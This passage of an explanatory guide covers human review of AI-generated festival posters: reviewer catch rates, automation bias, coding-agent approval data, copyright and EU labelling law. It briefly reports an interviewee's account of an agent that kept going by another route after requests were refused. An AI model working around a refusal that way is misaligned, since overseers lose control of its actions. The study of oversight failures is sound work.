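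If 6 of the 976 designs are faulty, a reviewer with a 70% catch rate has about a 75% chance of finding at least one fault in a sample of 300. The organisers should therefore decide beforehand what to do if the reviewer finds one or two. A single fault in 300 raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%, which could justify a larger sample. The response should also depend on the kind of fault. If the singer's name is misspelt in one ad, somebody should check the other 23 for that act.

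The sample should include at least one ad for every act and every combination of format and language, since a fault in a shared element affects the whole group. The first 300 ads the system produces are a poor sample because faults may arise later in the run.

Sampling estimates how many faults there are but leaves most of them in place. It doesn't suit faults that the festival must never release, such as a picture of something on the banned list.

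### Why reviewers miss rare faults

The calculation so far has assumed a catch rate of 70%, but the rate tends to fall as faults become rarer. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to find a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. People missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. The drop was steeper in a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

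An automatic filter therefore reduces the value of a human review by leaving fewer faults to catch and by making the reviewer less likely to notice them. If reviewers catch 50% of faults after the filter instead of 70%, each review saves only 61 cents, and a released fault has to cost about $650 before reviewing everything pays for itself.

People who search for rare things also become reluctant to report them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 results from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted more evidence before they would answer "present", but their ability to tell a target from a non-target didn't change reliably. Radiologists and airport screeners showed no reliable advantage over novices, so hiring an experienced reviewer may not solve the problem. Smaller studies reported larger effects, which may mean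 the published average is too high.

The shift was also larger when people learned after every search whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. The festival should therefore avoid software that tells the reviewer they were right each time they approve a poster with no faults.

Boredom may explain much of why reviewers miss rare faults. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people each search 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. A quarter of the searches were followed by a question about whether the person had been thinking about the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses that occurred when targets were rare. This suggests keeping review sessions short, perhaps 20 posters at a time, though the experiment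 didn't test breaks.

Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research in which the pay needed to get people to check AI output consistently rises sharply as errors become rarer, because almost all of their effort goes into checking work that turns out to be correct. An organisation might then rationally accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

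None of these experiments used posters. Searching for a known object is fairly similar to checking for a missing logo, but less similar to noticing that the software has added a guitarist who isn't in the band. The effect will probably go in the same direction for posters, but the exact percentages won't carry over.

### When the reviewer follows the software

A reviewer who sees the software's verdict may stop checking independently. In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people judged whether images contained more dark or light cells. On images where a simulated AI gave wrong advice, people who saw the advice made errors 35% of the time, compared with 4% for people who worked without it. Telling people that the AI could be wrong only lowered the error rate to 32%. A notice saying "AI can make mistakes" is unlikely to be enough for the festival.

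Explanations can make people follow advice more without improving their decisions. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment that tested this. In it, 228 people made 3,002 decisions in screening 48 early-stage innovations. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. An earlier version of the study, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2024), describes the screeners as 72 experts and 156 members of the community around MIT Solve, a programme that supports social innovations.

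Lane and colleagues compared people screening ideas alone with two groups who had AI help, one that saw only the AI's recommendations and one that also saw explanations. Both groups with AI help made better decisions than the people working alone. They were also 19% more likely to agree with the AI's recommendation, especially when it was to reject an idea. Screeners who saw explanations followed the AI more than those who saw only recommendations, but decided no better. They seemed to respond to how persuasive the explanation was and whether it was consistent across the criteria. The study also found signs that explanations may lead people to reject promising but unconventional ideas.

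Following the AI was often the right choice in that experiment, so the result doesn't justify always hiding its advice. But it is a problem for a checkpoint meant to catch the AI's mistakes. If the festival's AI judge rejects a strange but brilliant poster and gives a fluent reason, the reviewer may agree, and nobody will learn of the mistake, whereas the public can at least complain about a poster that was wrongly approved.

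### How often people approve without looking

The best recent data on approval habits come from AI coding agents. Many of these agents ask permission before they change a file or run a command, so their users face many small checkpoints.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97% of these requests. Most requests are safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore also ran a test with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

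At a catch rate of 13.6%, reviewing the festival's unfiltered designs would save about 82 cents per review, far less than the $2 each one costs. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have cared less than a festival organiser would. Anthropic also published the results to support replacing these requests with an automatic check, which blocked most of the same commands. Even so, the test is valuable because it measured what people did instead of asking them.

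People describe themselves as more careful than that. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of using a fast tool.

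The same users can be demanding when a decision seems worth their attention. According to Anthropic, they rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented before starting work. A plan leaves more room for disagreement than a routine command, so care may not fully explain the difference between the two rates. Still, the difference suggests that the festival will get more from a reviewer by asking for opinions on 40 poster ideas than for 1,000 routine approvals.

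Experienced users seem to move from approving each step to interrupting when something goes wrong. Anthropic data published in February 2026, summarised in Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, show that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones, according to a copy of the report in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

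Resilient Cyber calls this a deliberate change of strategy, while The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stresses that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the numbers. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and the figures don't show whether they catch more mistakes. For the festival, interrupting suits drafting posters, but printing still needs a checkpoint.

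### Judging before seeing the AI's verdict

An obvious remedy for over-reliance is to have reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 86 people who judged whether two photographs showed the same person. The AI was right 92.5% of the time. In one condition, people saw its answer alongside the photographs. In another, they answered first. They saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs, and could then change their own.

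Deciding before seeing the AI's advice reduced how often people switched to a wrong answer the AI had given, from 2.12% of all decisions to 0.9%. But in another 1.92% of decisions, the person independently made the same mistake as the AI, so no disagreement prompted a second look. In total, 2.82% of decisions matched wrong advice. Overall accuracy was 93.2%, not significantly different from that of people who saw the advice straight away.

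Letting people ask for advice when they wanted it didn't improve accuracy either. They asked in about 27% of cases, usually seemed to do so when they were unsure, and followed the advice more than people who saw it automatically.

The festival should still have the reviewer decide first at a gate meant to catch the judge's errors, so that the organisers can compare two separate opinions. They shouldn't expect this to raise the catch rate by itself. Deciding first helps most when the reviewer and the program catch different faults, so the reviewer should concentrate on meaning and leave contrast ratios to the program.

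### Showing the brief and the consequence

A reviewer can't spot a wrong date without knowing the right one, so the review screen should show the poster at a readable size next to the relevant facts from the brief, including the act's name, date, stage and sponsors. It should also show what approval will do, for example "prints 500 copies tonight; cannot be undone".

Lack of this information has contributed to bad approvals of software agents' actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents that work on people's files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files, so the user couldn't make an informed choice. The reports don't show how much a better screen would help.

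Salerno and colleagues similarly recommend showing whether an action can be reversed and asking for extra confirmation when it can't. They warn against simply adding more information, since 42% of their respondents sometimes reduced or skipped their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or overload. For a poster, five facts from the brief will probably help a reviewer more than a page of the judge's reasoning.

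### Planting faults

Airports in many countries test their screeners by inserting images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real bags. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. People searched for letters that rarely appeared, and the program mixed in extra displays that always contained a target and revealed it after each answer. In one experiment with 32 people, detection of the real targets rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, without a significant increase in false alarms.

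The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. In another experiment, people looked for both Ts and Os. When the planted targets were all one letter, people got no better at detecting the other. Planting wrong dates may therefore not help a reviewer spot a missing sponsor. The festival would need to plant every kind of fault it cares about, which it can't do for faults nobody has thought of.

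Planting enough faults to raise the catch rate could also be too expensive. The experiment with 32 people used one planted target for every three real displays. At that rate, 1,000 designs would need about 333 planted faults, which would cost $667 to review. Raising the catch rate by 7.6 percentage points would catch about two more of the 30 real faults, saving about $456. Planting fewer faults might work nearly as well, but Becker and colleagues tested only high rates like this one.

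Planting even a few faults is still a useful way to measure how many a reviewer catches. If the reviewer finds 14 of 20, the catch rate is probably between 48% and 85%. That estimate is rough, but much better than assuming 70%. The system must block the planted designs from release, whatever the reviewer decides.

Becker and colleagues list other remedies that failed: making people wait before answering, showing them which parts of the picture they hadn't looked at, and splitting the display in two. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven methods, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped. These bursts also increased false alarms, and each false alarm on a festival poster means redoing good work.

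A second reviewer could be worth the cost for posters but not for most ads. If two people each caught 70% of faults independently, together they would catch 91%. For the unfiltered designs, the second review would save another $1.26 per design, so at $2 per review it would pay only if a released fault cost more than about $317. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a fault that is hard for one person to see is often hard for another.

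### Sending the risky designs to a person

Reviewing becomes worthwhile again if the festival can tell where the faults are likely to be. Suppose the program flags 100 of the 976 filtered designs as risky, and these include 4 of the 6 remaining faults. Reviewing those 100 would save $5.60 per design, while reviewing the other 876 would save about 32 cents per design. The organisers could therefore review the whole risky group, for $200, and only a random sample of the rest.

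Designs could count as risky if they have an unusual layout, a long name, newly translated text or a performer's face that the software has redrawn. Disagreement between two automated judges could also signal risk. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* supports this approach, arguing that oversight is easier when an AI is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. An AI that makes fewer mistakes but makes them at random can be harder to supervise.

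Automattic's *Design Writing* (2026) describes a simple review tool already in use. The company, which runs WordPress.com, built it for AI agents that write interface text. A fixed program checks for 47 banned words and 33 banned patterns, and the tool flags matters of judgement for a person to review. Automattic doesn't report how many bad texts get through.

Routing rules can fail too. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Rules that people wrote in advance blocked fewer unwanted actions than approving each action or having a model review it. The festival should therefore plant some faults among the designs it has classed as safe and keep sampling that group. If faults keep appearing in the sample, the rules are routing the wrong designs to the reviewer.

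### Letting the reviewer edit

A reviewer who can only approve or reject a design may let small faults through. If rejecting a poster means waiting a day for a new version, the reviewer may be tempted to approve one with a slightly cramped sponsor logo. Letting the reviewer move the logo makes it easier to fix the fault than to justify ignoring it.

There is little direct evidence that reviewers catch more faults when they can interrupt, redirect or stop an agent. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69% of practitioners said they did this when necessary, but the survey didn't test whether it helped them catch more faults. An edit can also introduce a new fault, so the automatic checks should run again afterwards.

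Reviewers need a way to tell the software how much to abandon when they reject something. One of the practitioners interviewed had refused several of an agent's requests, but the agent continued by another route, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still complying with the refusal. Similarly, a festival reviewer who rejects a picture of a burning guitar might get back a burning drum kit. Separate buttons for "fix this detail" and "drop this idea" would prevent some of these problems.

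### Signs that a review has become a formality

A high approval rate is weak evidence of a problem. If 3% of designs are faulty, a perfect reviewer approves 97% of them, the same share that Claude Code's users approved. Other signs are more useful:

- Planted faults get through, especially late in a session.
- The reviewer spends five seconds on a poster that takes 20 seconds to read.
- Every rejection matches a warning from the software, and the reviewer never finds anything else.
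- The written reasons are blank or identical.
- The public or the acts report faults in designs that the reviewer approved.
- The schedule leaves no time to redo a rejected design, so everyone knows that it will go out anyway.
- The reviewer has no authority to delay the printing.

Some of these problems have little to do with attention. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that he wasn't going to read anything with three hours left to deliver. An earlier deadline might help a reviewer in that position, but planted faults and a better screen won't.

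If the problem remains, the organisers should redo the cost calculation with the catch rate they measured. Without a filter, and with the other illustrative figures unchanged, a $2 review costs more than it saves once the catch rate falls below about 33%. Below that rate, unless the law requires the review, they would do better to spend the money on stronger automatic checks and have a person look carefully at the 40 posters.

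## When law or ownership calls for a human contribution

Few laws require a person to approve a poster before release. More often, a human contribution changes the festival's legal position, such as whether it can stop others from copying the poster or has to tell people that AI made it. Laws differ in which contributions count, so an approval that satisfies one law may have no effect under another.

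### Why a prompt doesn't make someone an author

US copyright protects the way a person expresses an idea, not the idea itself. For example, "a singer in a forest lit by lanterns" is an idea, while a particular drawing of it, with its own trees, pose and light, is expression. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (January 2025) concludes that with current technology, a prompt alone doesn't make its writer the author of the result, because the AI system determines how the idea is expressed.

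The Office tested this by giving Google's Gemini a detailed prompt for a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The image matched some of the instructions but not others. Gemini also filled in the cat's breed, pose and expression, and added a human hand to hold the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different cat.

In the Office's view, rewriting a prompt many times doesn't make the user the author, because repeated attempts don't give the user more control over the result. The effort involved doesn't count either, since US copyright rewards originality, not effort. Picking the best result is also not enough. Daniel Gervais, a law professor whose comments the Office cites, compared this to walking into a gallery in search of a painting of an elephant at sunset and finding one that fits. By this reasoning, approving 1,000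 finished designs doesn't make an organiser the author of any of them.

Some human contributions do qualify for protection. One artist drew a mask with roses by hand and had an AI system turn it into a realistic picture. The Office registered the work, but only for the parts of the drawing that remained visible. It refused to register a picture made by applying the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* to the applicant's photograph, because the photograph was not clearly recognisable in the output. A person can also gain protection by editing an AI image creatively or arranging several elements, as the author of a comic book did with AI pictures and her own text. An arrangement of only two or three elements is usually not enough, so a poster with one AI picture, a name and a date might not qualify.

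Copyright law affects the choice of when the designer steps in. Writing an idea for each act may be the easiest way to get varied posters, but in the United States it gives the designer no copyright in them. If the designer instead draws a sketch that stays visible in the finished poster, the designer holds copyright in at least the part they drew.

### Two American lawsuits

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register copyright in a picture with his AI system as the author and himself as the owner. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court agreed in 2025 that copyright requires a human author. The Supreme Court declined without comment to hear his appeal on 2 March 2026 (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The ruling therefore stands, but it concerns a picture that Thaler said the machine made on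 its own. It leaves open how much a person has to contribute (The Decoder, *Supreme Court AI copyright decision sounds sweeping but actually settles very little*).

Jason Allen's case is closer to what designers do. Allen used the image model Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won first place at the Colorado State Fair. He used more than 600 prompts and argues that Midjourney is a creative tool like a camera, according to *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough* (Brooks, 2026). He retouched the generated picture in Photoshop, enlarged it and tried to register copyright in the whole image.

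The U.S. Copyright Office gives its side of the case in *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a court brief from January. The Office accepted that Allen's retouching added creative authorship, and says he could probably have registered the work if he had disclaimed the AI-generated material, which he declined to do. The Office argues that approving a result "is not enough" to make someone its author. Allen also refused to disclose his prompts, saying it would be like explaining a magic trick, so the Office could not compare his instructions with the picture.

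Myers (2026), in *Can Humans Claim Authorship Of AI-Assisted Artwork?*, described the case as still pending on 25 November and said both sides were asking the judge to decide it without a trial. Until the judge rules, the Office's view is the working rule for registration, but it is one party's argument about the law.

Allen reasonably argues that photographers also benefit from luck and still own their pictures. The Office replies that a photographer chooses the angle, position and exposure, whereas one short Midjourney prompt for an owl-shaped pitcher produced twelve quite different pitchers. That evidence comes from an old model, and the Office accepts that its conclusion could change if prompts came to give users enough control. But it adds that users have less control when a system rewrites their prompts internally. The festival's pipeline would do this when a language model expands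 the brief into 1,000 instructions.

### A registration for about ten minutes of editing

The human work needed may be small. On 30 January 2025 the US Copyright Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, an image made entirely of AI-generated material, after refusing to register it the previous August. Kent Keirsey generated a picture from a short prompt, then repeatedly selected an area, had the software fill it with something new and chose among the results. The changes took about 10 minutes, according to Patry Copyright Blog's *Cheese and AI* (2025), and the final picture doesn't look very different from the first.

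Keirsey runs Invoke, the company whose software he used, so he had a commercial reason to seek the registration. Invoke (2025) explains that the application covered how he selected, coordinated and arranged the new parts, but not the parts themselves. Copying the whole composition might therefore infringe his copyright, but copying a single AI-generated detail probably would not.

Keirsey also recorded the whole process on video. Winshel (2025), in *U.S. Copyright Office Grants Registration to AI-Generated Artwork*, concludes that such records are valuable and that the threshold isn't especially high, but notes that the strength of the protection will become clear only when courts hear infringement claims. By January 2026 the Office had registered thousands of works made with AI, so this registration wasn't a rare exception.

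When a person chooses parts of a picture and decides which go together and where, the resulting combination is something the system didn't produce by itself, whereas a person who picks one picture out of ten is choosing something the system composed entirely. The difference can be small, and the Office decides case by case.

### Britain, China and other countries

In Britain, the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 could protect even the output of a fully autonomous pipeline, because it covers works that a computer generates without a human author. The Act treats the person who makes the arrangements necessary for the work's creation as its author, and protection lasts 50 years from the date of making. For the festival, that person could be whoever commissioned and set up the run, even if nobody edited the posters. In early 2025 the British government was consulting on whether to keep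 this provision, so the organisers should check its current status before relying on it.

Chinese courts have given more weight to prompting. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court protected an image made with Stable Diffusion and named the user as its author. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary, the court found that the user's selection of over 150 prompts and his later adjustments reflected his own intellectual achievement. Allen reported four times as many prompts, but the U.S. office treated the number as irrelevant. The Beijing ruling shows that such a claim can succeed in China, but it doesn't bind other Chinese courts.

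Guidelines in Japan take a middle position, with relevant factors that include the detail of the instructions, the number of attempts, the selection among outputs and later human changes. The Decoder reports that a Munich court recently refused to protect AI images it found generic and not reworked, but did not rule out protecting images with substantial human input. If the festival sells its posters abroad, hand editing is the safest contribution, because more of these countries give weight to it than to prompting.

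### When the European Union requires a label

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required labels on certain AI-generated content since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). The festival would normally be a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system professionally. The company that supplies the image model is the provider and has a separate duty to add marks that machines can detect. Hogan Lovells' *The European Commission issues draft guidelines on the transparency requirements*, a law firm's note written before this year's amendment to the Act was final, gives 2 December 2026 as the date for that duty. The amendment's much longer delays apply to high-risk AI systems, not to the festival's labels.

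For text, a human review can remove the need for a label. The rule covers AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. It makes an exception if a person has reviewed the text, or an editor has exercised control over it, and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. In the full guidelines, the European Commission (2026) sets a demanding standard for this review:

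- A person with relevant knowledge examines the substance and at least checks the facts. A spelling check, an automated review or a quick approval doesn't qualify.
- The public can easily find out who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them.
- No AI system makes substantive changes after the sign-off. If one does, the exception no longer applies.

Most of the festival's wording falls outside this rule, because the Commission excludes advertising copy that makes no claims about matters such as health, consumer safety or sustainability. An AI-written storm warning on the festival's website would probably fall within it, and an ad that calls the festival carbon-neutral might too. If software translates the warning, the reviewer has to understand each language well enough to check the facts. A review that is only a formality does not count, even if the text turns out to be correct.

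Images have no such exception, so the festival has to label an AI-generated image that is a deep fake even if someone reviewed it carefully. The term is broader than in everyday use and covers images, audio and video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Commission also counts things that could plausibly exist, and content can be a deep fake even if nobody intended to deceive.

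A photorealistic picture of the headliner on a stage where she never performed would probably need a label, but a picture of a dragon playing a guitar wouldn't. Resizing a real photograph, correcting its colours or extending its background for a wider ad format usually has too little effect on how people see it to require a label. An AI-generated product image counts as a deep fake if it could mislead people about the product, for example by making it look better than it is. A realistic picture of a spotless, half-empty campsite could mislead people in the same way.

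Works that are evidently artistic or creative get a lighter rule, which lets the publisher place the label where it doesn't spoil the work. The festival's posters may not qualify, because the Commission reads the category strictly, judges advertisements case by case, and applies the normal rule when a deep fake is both informative and creative.

People have to be able to see the label at first sight, so the provider's hidden mark isn't enough. On a very large platform, the festival can use the platform's own labelling tool if the result is clear, but a printed poster needs a printed label. A voluntary code of practice, announced in the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), sets out practical steps, and organisations that sign it can use it to show that they comply. If an outside agency makes the posters, the contract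 should specify who decides on the label, as Stephenson Harwood advises in its *EU AI Act update*.

### Who answers for a misleading ad or an unsafe product

The European Commission notes that a label doesn't make a misleading ad lawful or replace a performer's rights over their own face and voice. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits traders from misleading consumers, and it treats anyone acting on a trader's behalf as a trader. If the software advertises a headliner who isn't coming, the festival is responsible for the ad, and its agency may be too. The festival can't blame the software, and the ban applies even if nobody meant to mislead.

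Product safety works in a similar way. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes manufacturers liable for damage their defective products cause, even if they were not at fault. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A company counts as a manufacturer if it has a product designed and sells it under its own name. If the festival sold an AI-designed lamp under its name and the lamp caught fire, an injured buyer would have to prove the defect and the damage, but not that the festival had been careless.

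Neither directive requires a person to approve each design, and an approval wouldn't excuse a misleading ad or a dangerous lamp. A useful check of the lamp would involve an engineer and a safety test, because a designer's approval of its shape doesn't show that it's safe.

### Records for the festival

The festival should decide which records it needs before the designer starts, because it can't film the process afterwards. An approval log records who accepted each poster, but it doesn't show what that person contributed to the picture.

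| Purpose | Human step | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| US copyright in a poster | Designer supplies a sketch that stays visible, or edits and arranges several elements | Dated sketch, untouched AI image, layered final file, screen recording |
| UK protection for a computer-generated work | Someone makes the arrangements for creating it | Who commissioned and set up the run, and when |
| Copyright claim in China | Someone develops the prompts and adjusts the results | Every prompt, setting and intermediate image |
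| No AI label on public-interest text in the EU | A competent person checks the substance, and a named person or body takes responsibility | Reviewer's name, facts checked, changes made, approved version |
| Correct labelling of realistic images in the EU | Someone decides whether the image is a deep fake; approval doesn't remove the duty | Reason for the decision and a copy with its label |
| Defence against a complaint about an ad | None required, but someone or a program should check the facts | The confirmed facts and the ad as the public saw it |

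The records for text match the advice in William Fry's *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published* to document editorial workflows and name who is responsible. For an ad, the festival needs to save both the approved and published versions, because a platform may have altered the picture in between, as happened to REI.

A copyright application in the United States should also state briefly which parts AI generated. These are easy to identify by comparing the untouched AI image with the final poster. If the designer is a freelancer, the festival will usually need a written contract that transfers the rights, because copyright normally belongs first to the author.

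Keeping a full record of all 1,000 designs would be excessive. Most of the ads will be worthless after the festival, and their copyright will mainly cover whatever they carry over from the designer's posters. An automatic log of prompts, checks and published versions is enough for the ads. Screen recordings make more sense for the master layout and for any posters the festival plans to sell as prints or put on T-shirts, because copying those would cost the festival money.
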